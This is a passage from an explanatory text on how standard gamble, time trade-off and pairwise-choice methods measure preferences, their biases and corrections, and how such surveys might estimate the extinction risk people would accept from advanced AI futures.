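The standard gamble usually gives a higher weight than the time trade-off for the same state of health, so at least one of them must reflect something besides how good the state is. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared the answers of 97 students in Rotterdam to both kinds of question. For a state with slight difficulty walking and doing usual activities, the average weight was 0.75 from the gamble and 0.67 from the time trade-off. For a worse state with severe pain, the weights were 0.52 and 0.39.

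The gap can affect spending decisions. Lipman (2020), in *Decisions About Health*, imagines a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores full health to people with moderate trouble walking and slight pain. It costs about €51,000 per QALY with the students' time trade-off weight and €68,000 with their gamble weight.

Other studies have found smaller gaps. In *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*, the average difference was 0.03. It grew with the severity of the state and was no smaller when people decided together. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, reviewed twelve studies and found an average difference of 0.01 between the time trade-off and other direct methods. Six of the eight comparisons were with the standard gamble, which gave the higher weight in five of them, by at most 0.06. But most of these studies asked patients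 about their own, often mild, conditions, and two weights that are both close to 1 can't differ much. Individual answers can also differ far more than the averages do. Among patients with psoriasis, a skin disease, one person's two answers could easily differ by 0.4 in either direction.

### Why the methods disagree

The usual formulas assume that people weigh outcomes by the stated probabilities and value every year of life equally. People depart from these assumptions in several ways, which affect the standard gamble and time trade-off differently. The economist Han Bleichrodt proposed this in 2002 as an explanation for why the two methods give different results, and later researchers have tested it.

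Probability weighting is the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger, and large ones as smaller, than they are. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from choices about money that people treat a 90% chance of a gain as about 71%, and a 10% chance of a loss as about 17%. A gamble with a 90% chance of full health therefore seems worse than it is, so respondents demand better odds, which raises the weight given to the health state. The effect reverses when the chance of full health is below about a third, but few health states have weights that low. Probability weighting does not affect the time trade-off, which involves no probabilities.

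Loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain, makes the weights from both methods too high. Whether an outcome is a loss depends on the reference point, the situation a person compares it with. In a standard gamble, the reference point is probably the state offered for certain, so full health is a gain and death is a loss. Loss-averse respondents therefore want a higher chance of full health before they accept the gamble. In a time trade-off, they gain health but lose years of life, so they give up fewer years than they would without loss aversion.

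Many people also discount later years, valuing them less than earlier ones. The years given up in a time trade-off come at the end of life, where these people value them least. The usual formula counts those years in full, so it overstates the sacrifice and makes the weight too low. Discounting doesn't affect the standard gamble, because full health and the state being valued last equally long.

Scale compatibility is people's tendency to give extra importance to the unit they answer in. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues argue in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (2004) that people who answer in years focus more on years and give up fewer of them, which raises the health state's weight. Lipman lists the effect as lowering the weight, but the argument for a rise seems more convincing. In a standard gamble, the direction is unclear because people may focus on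 either the chance of full health or the chance of death.

| Tendency | Effect on gamble weight | Effect on time trade-off weight |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | Usually higher | None |
| Loss aversion | Higher | Higher |
| Discounting later years | None | Lower |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Probably higher |

### Correcting the gamble

The correction comes from prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people actually choose under risk. In the invented AI interview, the correction takes the certain option, the caretaker future, as the reference point. If the caretaker future has a weight of U, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − U and a loss of U. A respondent is indifferent when the two balance:

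w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here w⁺(p) is the weight the respondent gives to the chance of the gain, w⁻(1 − p) is the weight they give to the chance of the loss, and λ is how many times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)].

If people took probabilities at face value and λ were 1, this would reduce to the usual formula, U = p. Tversky and Kahneman used the curve

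w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and estimated λ at 2.25.

The invented respondent was indifferent at a 90% chance of the self-governed future. The correction lowers the caretaker future's weight from 0.90 to about 0.65, calculated as 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170). The extinction risk this person would supposedly accept rises from 10% to 35%. The correction also reverses the earlier policy comparison, and the fast policy now leads by 0.86 to 0.78.

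Other assumptions give quite different results for the same answer.

| Assumption | Corrected weight | Implied acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 10% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's figures, caretaker future as reference point | 0.65 | 35% |
| The same, without loss aversion (λ = 1) | 0.81 | 19% |
| The Rotterdam students' median figures, caretaker future as reference point | 0.77 | 23% |
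| Tversky and Kahneman's figures, extinction as reference point | 0.71 | 29% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's figures, self-governed future as reference point | 0.83 | 17% |

The last two rows use simpler formulas. If extinction is the reference point, every other outcome is a gain and U = w⁺(p). If the self-governed future is the reference point, every other outcome is a loss and U = 1 − w⁻(1 − p). Neither formula includes loss aversion because the respondent never weighs a loss against a gain.

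The students' median λ was 2 and their median values of γ were 0.92 and 0.84, so they distorted probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's figures imply. But λ ranged from 1 to 3.52 across the middle half of the students. With the students' median curves, this range alone would put the corrected weight between 0.87 and 0.65.

The two policies tie at a weight of 0.88. All the corrected weights here are below that, so in this example whether to correct matters more than which figures to use.

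### Correcting the time trade-off

If a respondent discounts continuously at a rate *r*, then *T* years are worth (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* to them. For someone who accepts 7 years in the self-governed future in place of 10 in the caretaker future, a rate of 5% gives

weight = (1 − e^(−0.35)) / (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.295 / 0.393 ≈ 0.75,

compared with 0.70 before correction. The weight would be 0.73 at a rate of 3% and 0.80 at 10%.

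The correction is larger for longer lives. At a 5% discount rate, accepting 21 years in place of 30 gives a weight of 0.84, compared with 0.70 uncorrected. This complicates the check for whether the caretaker future gets worse with time, which compares answers to a 10-year and a 30-year question. Someone who discounts at 5% and accepts 7 years in place of 10 should accept about 17.5 in place of 30, even if the future gets no worse. An analyst who ignored discounting would get a weight of 0.58 from the second answer and might wrongly conclude that the future gets worse with time.

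No single discount rate suits everybody. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, measured how 147 members of the Dutch public valued earlier and later years. They found that 37% gave more weight to earlier years and 49% gave more weight to later ones. For the second group, the correction lowers the time trade-off value instead of raising it. At a discount rate of −5%, for example, a value of 0.70 becomes 0.65.

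Correcting for loss aversion also lowers the weight. If the reference point is the full ten years in the caretaker future, and *s* is the share of the time that the respondent keeps, after any correction for discounting, then

U = *s* / [*s* + λ(1 − *s*)].

With λ = 2, a share of 0.70 gives a weight of 0.54. Correcting for 5% discounting as well gives 0.60. An analyst who corrected only for discounting would raise the weight above 0.70, even though the full correction lowers it.

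### Whether the corrected methods agree

If these tendencies explain the gap, correcting for them should close it. Van Osch and colleagues tried this with 45 people, two of whom they later excluded. The participants valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both methods. The researchers corrected the gamble answers using Tversky and Kahneman's figures, and the time trade-off answers using each person's own attitude to length of life. The time trade-off correction made almost no difference. For the gamble, they tried three reference points. When they treated every outcome as a gain, the gamble weights came closest to the time trade-off weights. When they used the health state as the reference point, which they think theory best supports, the gamble weights fell well below the time trade-off weights.

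The researchers argue from this that time trade-off scores are themselves too high. Their conclusion relies heavily on borrowed figures, since a lower λ would have brought the two methods' results closer together.

Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, combined 27 studies and reached the opposite conclusion, that errors in the time trade-off largely cancel out, so health services can use its weights uncorrected. They compared each method with ratings on a line. Ratings are influenced by the other states on the page, but they reasoned that this influence should average out over many studies. Time trade-off weights were nearly equal to ratings, differing by 0.04 standard deviations, while gamble weights were 0.23 standard deviations higher than ratings. Correcting the gamble for probability weighting reduced that difference to 0.09, and also correcting for loss aversion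 removed it.

This is a much larger body of evidence, but some rating errors, such as people's reluctance to use the ends of the scale, may not average out. The researchers also corrected each study's average instead of individual answers, which can give a different result because the correction is nonlinear.

In their 2019 experiment, Lipman and colleagues measured each student's probability weighting, loss aversion and attitude to length of life, then used those measurements, rather than figures from other studies, to correct that student's answers.

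| EQ-5D state | Gamble, before | Time trade-off, before | Gamble, after | Time trade-off, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 31221 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 32341 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant. In Lipman's example, the treatment would now cost about €36,000 or €37,000 per QALY, depending on the method. But this agreement depended on a fairly technical decision. When the researchers fitted smooth curves like Tversky and Kahneman's to each student's choices, gaps of about 0.10 between the methods remained.

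The corrected weights are also hard to believe. A year with slight difficulty in walking and in usual activities would be worth only half a healthy year, whereas the Dutch value set gives the same state a weight of 0.88. The students' uncorrected weights were already low, and the correction lowered them further.

Lipman suggests that the methods may agree after correction only because correction squeezes all weights towards the middle of the scale. In the student data, squeezing can explain only a small part of the agreement. Correction shrank the gap between the methods by 70% or more, but it shrank the distance between the best and worst of the three states by about a fifth.

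### What people would want on reflection

Supporters of correction argue that a health-state weight should measure health, not a person's attitude to risk or time. The argument is strongest for discounting. Health services often discount future years when they calculate the benefits of a treatment. If the weights already reflect respondents' discounting, the calculation counts discounting twice. Lipman suggests removing it from the weights and letting policymakers decide how much to discount. They could treat loss aversion the same way, correcting the weights and then giving extra value to treatments that prevent a loss of health if they thought it justified.

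The case against correction is that loss aversion may be part of what people want. Lipman cites a 2002 paper by Huber and colleagues, who point out that often nobody can tell whether loss aversion is a mistake or whether losses hurt more. Others have argued that people may deliberately overweight the chance of an outcome because they think the outcome deserves more attention. If so, correction replaces people's preferences with the analyst's theory of how they ought to choose. As of 2020, no country had adopted corrected weights in its guidelines.

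One way to settle the matter would be to ask respondents. In another of Lipman's experiments, 119 students valued five health states by both methods. They then saw the two resulting weights for each state on a scale, without being told which method had produced which, and chose the one that better represented their view. They chose the time trade-off weight 349 times and the standard gamble weight 246 times, and the difference came mostly from the two worst states. They could then adjust the weight they had chosen, and did so downwards 206 times and upwards 127 times.

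The students seem to have preferred the lower number more than any particular method. When the gamble had produced the lower weight, they chose the gamble by 115 to 68. So their choices don't clearly support correction, even though it also lowers weights. Marking a point on a scale is also much like giving a rating, and ratings have their own faults.

The 2022 study repeated the exercise with the Dutch public, using EuroQol's composite time trade-off. For a state with moderate problems in self-care, usual activities and anxiety, the average weight was 0.80 at first, 0.76 after respondents reviewed their answers, and 0.70 after the researchers' correction. On average, respondents revised their answers in the same direction as the correction, but by less. Lipman and colleagues suggest that the correction may be too large, but also that respondents may have stayed too close to the number they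 were shown. They also question whether a true weight exists.

The corrected weight for the worst health state was either −0.94 or −3.41, depending on which reference point the researchers assumed for the lead-time questions. Respondents' scale stopped at −1, so they could not confirm a figure like −3.41.

Correcting for discounting seems justified when the later calculation will discount again. The other corrections show how much a result depends on assumptions about people's choices, but the evidence for them is too weak to justify replacing the original answers.

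### What correction would need for an AI future

An AI study needs questions about very small risks, where correction has the largest effect. Suppose someone would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction to get the self-governed future instead of the caretaker future. The corrected limit is about 9% with Tversky and Kahneman's figures and 4% with the students' median figures. A limit of 0.1% becomes 1.9% with Tversky and Kahneman's figures. These corrected limits are guesses, because the lowest probability the student experiment used to measure weighting was 10%.

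A government that wants to know what risk of extinction people would accept may not need to correct their answers. Health services have some reason to remove attitudes to risk from gamble weights, because they use the weights to compare treatments even when no patient has to risk death. But a decision about advanced AI may itself be a gamble on extinction, and the uncorrected answer already shows the highest risk the respondent would accept. Correcting for probability weighting is easier to defend than correcting for loss aversion, because someone who treats a 1% chance as though it were 4% has arguably misjudged the number, while someone who gives extra weight to an irreversible loss may be thinking clearly.

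If researchers want to correct for loss aversion, they need a value of λ for this kind of loss. Lipman and colleagues measured it for years of life with three questions about coin tosses. In their example, the respondent expects to live a fixed number of years and finds a toss between gaining 5 years and losing 3 just acceptable, so the gain and the loss feel equally large. The respondent values a toss between gaining 5 years and no change as highly as 2 extra years for certain, and finds a toss between losing 3 years and no change as bad as losing 1 year for certain. A gain of 2 years therefore feels as large as a loss of 1, so λ is 2.

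These questions work because researchers can vary the number of years, but extinction has no smaller amounts, so they can't ask what sure loss is as bad as half an extinction. They could ask about numbers of deaths instead, and Lipman cites evidence that loss aversion and probability weighting also affect decisions about human lives. But people may feel quite differently about a disaster that leaves no survivors than about one that leaves some.

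The correction also depends on the reference point. Nobody lives in the caretaker future, so respondents may compare both options with today's world instead. For someone who prefers today's world to either AI future, everything in the gamble is a loss, and an answer of 0.90 is corrected to 0.83 instead of 0.65. If someone ranks today's world between the two AI futures, their answer requires another formula, which depends on the weight of today's world. The opening ranking of all three would help show which correction applies.

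The lifespan people expect can also act as a reference point. In two experiments, Lipman found that people gave up fewer years and accepted less risk when the question described a life shorter than they expected to live. A respondent who expects AI to make lives much longer might see even 40 more years as a loss, and give up very few of them.

Researchers also couldn't test a correction by checking whether it makes the methods agree, as they can in health. The collective gamble and the time trade-off have different zeros, so their weights could differ even after a perfect correction. A pilot study could avoid this by using a gamble in which only the respondent would risk death. If corrections measured on years of life made that gamble and the time trade-off give similar weights, there would be some reason to trust them for the respondent's own life, but applying them to extinction would still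 go beyond that evidence.

A study of the collective gamble should therefore publish the uncorrected answers first, with a range of corrected ones beside them. It could also tell the respondent who stopped at 10% that the corrected figure is 35%, and ask whether they would accept a 35% chance that everyone dies. If they refused, the correction could still be right, because the question repeats the gamble and could provoke the same loss aversion, but a government could hardly claim that they had agreed to that risk.

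## Detecting framing effects and inconsistent answers

A health-state weight can depend on which offer the interviewer makes first, how the question describes the odds and who conducts the interview. Correcting for attitudes to risk and time doesn't remove these effects. Health researchers check for them during and after the interview, and a large share of respondents often fail the checks.

### Where the offers start

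*A note on the expected biases in conventional iterative health state valuation* (Ternent and Tsuchiya, 2012) used research on willingness to pay to predict how a series of offers might distort the weights. People who are unsure may take the first offer as a hint and stay close to it. The range of answers shown may also influence them. In one willingness-to-pay study, average answers were 30% higher when a card listed amounts up to £1,000 than when it stopped at £100. Someone who refuses an offer and then gets a better one may also learn to hold out, which makes the weight too high.

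If the first offer corresponds to a weight of 0.5, all of these effects raise weights between 0 and 0.5, but they partly cancel out above 0.5. Some answers also take more questions to reach. In a widely used version of the UK time trade-off, a weight of 0.4 takes three questions and a weight of 0.375 takes five, so a tired respondent has a reason to settle for 0.4.

Ternent and Tsuchiya did not test these predictions, but *Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) confirmed the effect of the first offer in a web survey of 1,249 Norwegians. In the main experiment, 484 people valued eight health states by lead-time trade-off, starting from one of eleven offers. Each extra year in the first offer raised the average weight by 0.037, or by 0.019 excluding people whose answers looked confused. That adds up to a difference of 0.37 or 0.19 between the lowest and highest first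 offers.

The order of the eight states and the distances between them hardly changed. Respondents seem to have had fairly stable views about which states were worse and by how much, but not about where the whole group belonged on the scale. This is a problem for a gamble on AI futures, because a future's position on the scale determines the acceptable risk of extinction. If such a gamble were as sensitive to the first offer as the smaller estimate implies, starting at a 10% risk instead of 1% would lower the caretaker future's weight by about 0.017. That change would be trivial for a health state, but it would raise the highest extinction risk a respondent would accept from 1% to 2.7%.

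Researchers can make each offer independent of the previous answer. Feng, Hole and colleagues (2018) did this in *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* by giving respondents twelve separate choices. The drawback is that respondents never state an indifference point, so a statistical model has to estimate it.

Asking people to name the number of years themselves also avoids a series of offers, but may introduce other effects. In *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations*, Chinese adults with diabetes gave their own health a higher weight when they named the number than when they responded to a series of offers. With a rephrased question, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though only 33 people answered that version.

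### Wording, layout and attention

Tversky and Kahneman showed that people choose differently when told an operation has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. An interviewer could likewise describe a gamble on AI futures as a 90% chance of the self-governed future or a 10% chance that everyone dies. Interviewers should always state both figures and reverse their order for half the sample. Ternent and Tsuchiya also advise asking which of two lives people prefer, because some people say yes to almost anything when asked whether they would accept it.

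Layout can also affect answers. In *Valuing health states* (1996), Dolan, Gudex and colleagues tested the standard gamble and the time trade-off in two formats, an interview using a board and a booklet that people filled in themselves. They concluded that the booklets might be prone to framing effects for both methods, and that the time trade-off worked better than the standard gamble when both used boards.

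In *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, Lipman and Pachur studied what people look at during the two tasks. They hid each piece of information behind a box on the screen and recorded how long 167 people in the UK kept each box open. In the time trade-off, people divided their attention almost evenly between durations and health states. In the gamble, they paid less attention to durations and more to health states and probabilities, perhaps because the durations never changed.

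People who looked longer at durations gave higher time trade-off weights, and people who looked longer at probabilities gave higher gamble weights. These correlations were weak and don't prove that attention changes the answer, but they fit the earlier argument that people who focus on years give up fewer of them. The average gamble weights were 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the time trade-off weights even though the choices came in random order, so the order of offers can't be the only reason the two methods give different results.

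### Round numbers and refusals

Respondents tend to give round numbers. In the English EQ-5D study, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, time trade-off answers bunched at 1, 0.5 and 0. Rounding 0.93 to 0.95 does little harm. In a gamble on extinction, however, a respondent who means "very small" could give either 1% or 0.1%, which are both round numbers but differ by a factor of ten.

An answer of exactly 1 can also be a refusal to trade, which is common in health studies and sometimes has nothing to do with the health state. In *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*, Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016) asked interviewers in Indonesia about the problems they had. Some respondents believed that every word they spoke was a prayer, so they would not choose immediate death, however bad the alternative. Others were sure they could still do something useful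 in any state of health and would give up a year at most.

People may refuse every gamble on extinction for similar reasons, and excluding their answers would lower the average weight, as it does in the time trade-off. If half of respondents refused any risk and the other half gave the caretaker future an average weight of 0.80, excluding the refusals would lower the overall average from 0.90 to 0.80, which would be enough to put the fast policy ahead of the cautious one.

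Attema and colleagues report the argument that some people place an almost unlimited value on life, so it is wrong to exclude them. This seems right for people who understood the question. An interviewer can check whether they did by asking if they would accept even a one-in-a-million risk and, if not, why not.

### What interviewers do to the results

In EQ-5D, a health state that is worse than another on at least one dimension and better on none should not get a higher weight. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, checked this in 1,296 interviews from five Chinese cities. They found at least one illogical pair of answers in 44% of interviews, and 74 respondents (about 6%) made frequent and large errors.

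Interviewers accounted for some of these errors. The risk of frequent, large errors was about seven times as high with one of the twenty interviewers as with a typical colleague, although this estimate is very imprecise. Errors also became rarer as interviewers gained experience. In the pilot for *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, 14 of the 20 people gave ratings that contradicted the descriptions, such as rating a moderate problem as milder than a slight one. Better wording and more training greatly reduced the problem, and nearly all the remaining errors came from interviews by one interviewer, whom the researchers dropped.

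EuroQol now monitors interviewers while a study is running. In the Indonesian study, an interview counted as suspect if the interviewer spent less than three minutes on the practice example, did not explain states worse than dead, or finished the ten valuations in under five minutes, or if the respondent rated the worst state at least 0.5 higher than another state. Of the first 98 interviews, 53% were suspect. Purba and colleagues discarded all 98 and retrained the interviewers, after which all seven of their quality measures improved. Most of these measure how well interviewers follow the rules, so the improvement doesn't prove that the weights became more accurate.

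The English study used an early version of the EuroQol interview. Charles Manski, an economist who advised on the study, thought it was too early to use that version. He pointed to interviewer effects and signs that many respondents had not understood the questions. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, note that these criticisms are still disputed. They scored the same 7,169 people with the English value set and with the newer UK one, which came from a more closely monitored study. The overall averages differed by only 0.006, but among people who called their health very bad, the average was 0.313 with the English set and 0.243 with the UK one. The two studies also used different statistical models, so interview quality may explain only part of this gap.

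Interviewers in an AI study may have strong opinions about AI that could affect how they explain the options. If the interviews are by video call, researchers can assign respondents to interviewers at random and compare the average weights across interviewers. Respondents should also be alone. One woman in the Indonesian study chose immediate death in a trade-off but changed her answer when she saw her young daughter's shocked reaction.

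### What exclusion does to the results

Researchers often exclude respondents who fail a consistency check, but they don't agree on which checks to use. *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’* found different rules in each country. In Spain, Poland and Portugal, researchers excluded people for illogical answers only if the two weights differed by more than 0.5. Attema and colleagues warn that excluding everyone who rates a mild state below a severe one can remove up to half the sample.

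In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, 1,684 respondents were willing to trade some time. The researchers dropped most of them for answering too fast, giving the same value to every state, or giving inconsistent or uninformative answers, which left 525.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one illogical pair of answers | 44% |
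| Purba and colleagues, first 98 interviews | Suspect interview | 53% |
| *Valuing health-related quality of life* | The same value for every state, or the worst state valued no lower than the mildest | 8% |
| *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* | Fast, identical, inconsistent or uninformative answers | 69% of those willing to trade |

The rates can't be compared directly because the checks differ so much in strictness. A lenient check can also miss careless respondents. A check that uses only one pair of states would miss about half of the people who answer at random, because they have about an even chance of putting the two in the right order.

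Excluding respondents can greatly change the average. Augestad and colleagues ran a second experiment with the traditional UK time trade-off, in which the first offer was immediate death for one group and five healthy years for the other. The researchers excluded people who valued all eight states equally, valued none above being dead, or put the best state below the worst.

| First offer | Average weight, everyone | People excluded | Average weight after exclusion |
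|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | −0.08 | 33% | 0.28 |
| Five healthy years | 0.31 | 9% | 0.36 |

The first offer affected how many respondents appeared confused. Most of the gap between the groups disappeared after the exclusions, so the exclusions probably removed real misunderstandings. Very few people can seriously think that moderate difficulty with usual activities, the only problem in one of the eight states, is worse than death, but someone may sincerely prefer extinction to every AI future offered.

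Other results are less sensitive to exclusion rules. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* tried seven rules, and the order of the states stayed the same under all of them. The averages changed, however, and under two of the rules no value was below zero. The starting points also affected the ranking less than the position on the scale.

The logic test is harder to apply to AI futures. Everyone agrees that severe pain is worse than slight pain, but some people would welcome the end of paid work and others would hate it. A usable pair of futures has to differ in something nearly everyone dislikes. For instance, researchers could add a second caretaker future in which a tenth of households are poor and everything else is the same.

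### Real preferences or answers made up on the spot

Some inconsistency may be random error around a real preference, and most such errors cancel out in a large sample. But if people form a preference while answering, they will base it on whatever the question brings to mind, so their errors will tend to be in the same direction.

The best-known evidence for this comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In 1971 they offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Setting a price probably makes people think about the size of the prize. If a respondent prefers today's world to the caretaker future in a direct choice, but their answers to the gambles rank the two the other way round, researchers can't safely call either result the true preference.

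*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratings used in RLHF have the same problem. It examines two sets of scores that people gave to AI conversations and to potentially harmful requests. One person scored an exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

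The researchers also looked at 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four appeared to be mistakes in doing the task, and one was a real but unsettled opinion. These labels depend heavily on judgment. For example, the researchers assumed that nobody has a real opinion about a routine greeting.

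More worryingly, inconsistent answers can change group results. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and excluding the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that random noise can't easily explain this pattern. But part of it may be an artifact of the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

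The same could happen in a study of AI futures. A person who refuses every risk of extinction gives consistent answers, while people willing to take some risk have more chances to contradict themselves. If researchers exclude inconsistent respondents, people who refused will be overrepresented and the caretaker future's weight will rise.

A preference formed during an interview can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks option A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. They distinguish such a preference from answers that depend on surface wording or the order of the options.

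In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the fact that people's answers depend on the question. Their participants compared routes in a simple delivery game and knew how many points each event was worth. An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume a rule behind them, such as that people prefer the route that has collected more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions.

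In one experiment, the researchers displayed each route's score under one of these rules, without telling people to use it. In another, they trained people to apply a rule. Both clearly shifted choices towards the intended rule. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small effect. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. The wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. In one of these experiments, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted choices towards another.

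The participants' goal in the game never changed, so different choices did not mean different values. But asking about "better immediate outcomes" is arguably asking a different question, so a different answer isn't inconsistent. The training result matters more for an AI survey. If an interviewer taught respondents to multiply probabilities by values, their answers would fit expected utility theory closely. That would show that the training had worked, not that respondents already wanted to choose that way. The practice questions should therefore explain the task without recommending a way to answer it.

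### Large numbers and small risks

People also respond too little to the size of what is at stake. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Very small probabilities cause similar problems, though pictures can help. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found in 2001 that people's willingness to pay for a lower risk of death rose roughly in line with the size of the reduction when they saw the risks as arrays of dots, but not when they had no visual aid. A field of 1,000 dots with one red dot would probably make a 0.1% risk of extinction easier to grasp than a wheel with a sliver too thin to see.

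Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people handle several extinction risks at once. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three possible disasters. For each one, they saw how likely it was and how far the money could reduce it. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three, so the chance of survival is a product:

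chance of survival = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a disaster without any spending, *v* is the amount spent, and *a* is how much each unit of spending helps.

Because the chances of surviving each disaster multiply, money often does the most good where survival is least likely. Suppose there are two disasters, with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% makes it only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%, although the improvement looks far bigger.

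Participants spread the money too evenly. They responded fairly well to how much spending would help, but in a model fitted to their choices, the survival chances had only about a quarter of the influence they should have had. Describing the same problem as raising the chance of avoiding disaster made little difference, and neither did calculating the key ratio for people. (Some of the statistical tests could not have found a difference, because everyone's shares add up to 100%, but a more suitable test found none either.)

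These results include only the 2,072 people who passed a check on whether they understood the task. Between 34% and 59% of respondents, depending on the version, failed it. Even careful respondents therefore made the error, so excluding careless ones would not remove it.

The participants had been told to maximise survival and did not have to decide how much they valued it, so their misallocation was a calculation error. Surveys should therefore ask people how good or bad each AI future would be and leave analysts to work out which policy scores best. Elga and colleagues similarly suggest showing decision-makers whole spending plans, each labelled with its total risk. This is another reason for a gamble on AI futures to state only the total risk of extinction.

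Varying the number of deaths would test whether respondents are sensitive to scale. Suppose someone accepts at most a 1% risk that everyone dies. If they care only about the number of deaths, they should accept up to a 10% risk of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If they also care about future generations, they should accept an even higher risk. People who stop at about 1% in both versions are probably reacting to the idea of a catastrophe rather than its size.

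### Checks to publish

A study of AI futures should publish:

- the full wording and sequence of offers, with average weights for at least two randomly assigned starting points;
- the average weights when the question puts survival first and when it puts extinction first;
- the share of people who valued a clearly worse future more highly, and how far answers moved when the interviewer repeated a question;
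- the number of people who refused every risk, with their reasons;
- the average weight and failure rate for each interviewer;
- the risks people accepted when the disaster would kill a tenth of humanity and when it would kill everyone;
- the results with everyone included, and again under each exclusion rule, with the rules fixed before the interviews begin.

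## Using pairwise choices instead, as AI training does

In a pairwise choice, people say only which of two options is better. They don't have to find an indifference point, so most can answer online without an interviewer. Health researchers increasingly use pairwise choices for this reason, and AI developers rely on them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But a choice alone doesn't show how much better the preferred option is, or how much better or worse than death either one is.

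### How both fields came to ask the same question

In 2009 the EuroQol Group introduced the five-level version of EQ-5D, which raised the number of health states from 243 to 3,125. According to *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, this made interview studies much more expensive and led the group to explore pairwise choices. Another reason was that the time trade-off has trouble with states worse than being dead. Asking for a single choice also avoids making a series of offers, whose starting point can sway the answers.

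AI researchers had similar doubts about asking people for numbers. Whitfill and Slocum report that earlier researchers expected the numbers to be noisy, to mean different things to different evaluators, and to take too much mental effort to produce.

The two fields also analyse the answers with nearly the same mathematics. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* (Krabbe, 2013) traces this mathematics to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 treated each judgment as a true value plus a random error. In the 1950s Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula, and the economist Daniel McFadden later used the same mathematics to study decisions about freeway routes. The method spread from transport to marketing and then to health.

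### What the scores mean

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a score, *u*, and predicts how often people will choose A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the predicted share choosing A is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, 88%. Analysts calculate the difference in scores from the observed share choosing A, P, using u_A − u_B = ln[P/(1 − P)].

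The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. If the self-governed future scores 1 and the caretaker future 0, scores of 101 and 100 would fit the same choices equally well. Neither pair shows how far the caretaker future is from extinction.

The unit has no fixed meaning either, because it depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose people's true values are *v* and the typical size of their errors is *s*. They then choose A with probability

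1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)/s)),

and the model's scores are *v*/*s*. With a true difference of 2, a population with *s* = 1 chooses A 88% of the time. Another population cares just as much but makes errors twice as large, so it chooses A only 73% of the time, and its scores are half as far apart.

Very consistent choices can mislead too. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would score the two improvements as equally large.

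The formula also assumes a particular curve linking scores to choices, and the wrong curve can distort what a language model learns. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows how to train the model without assuming a particular curve. This kind of training needs no zero or fixed unit because it only has to favour some responses over others, and a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point determines how strongly it favours them. A government weighing a risk of extinction has no such limit to use in place of a fixed unit, so it needs to know where each future lies between extinction and the best outcome.

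### Adding years to the choice

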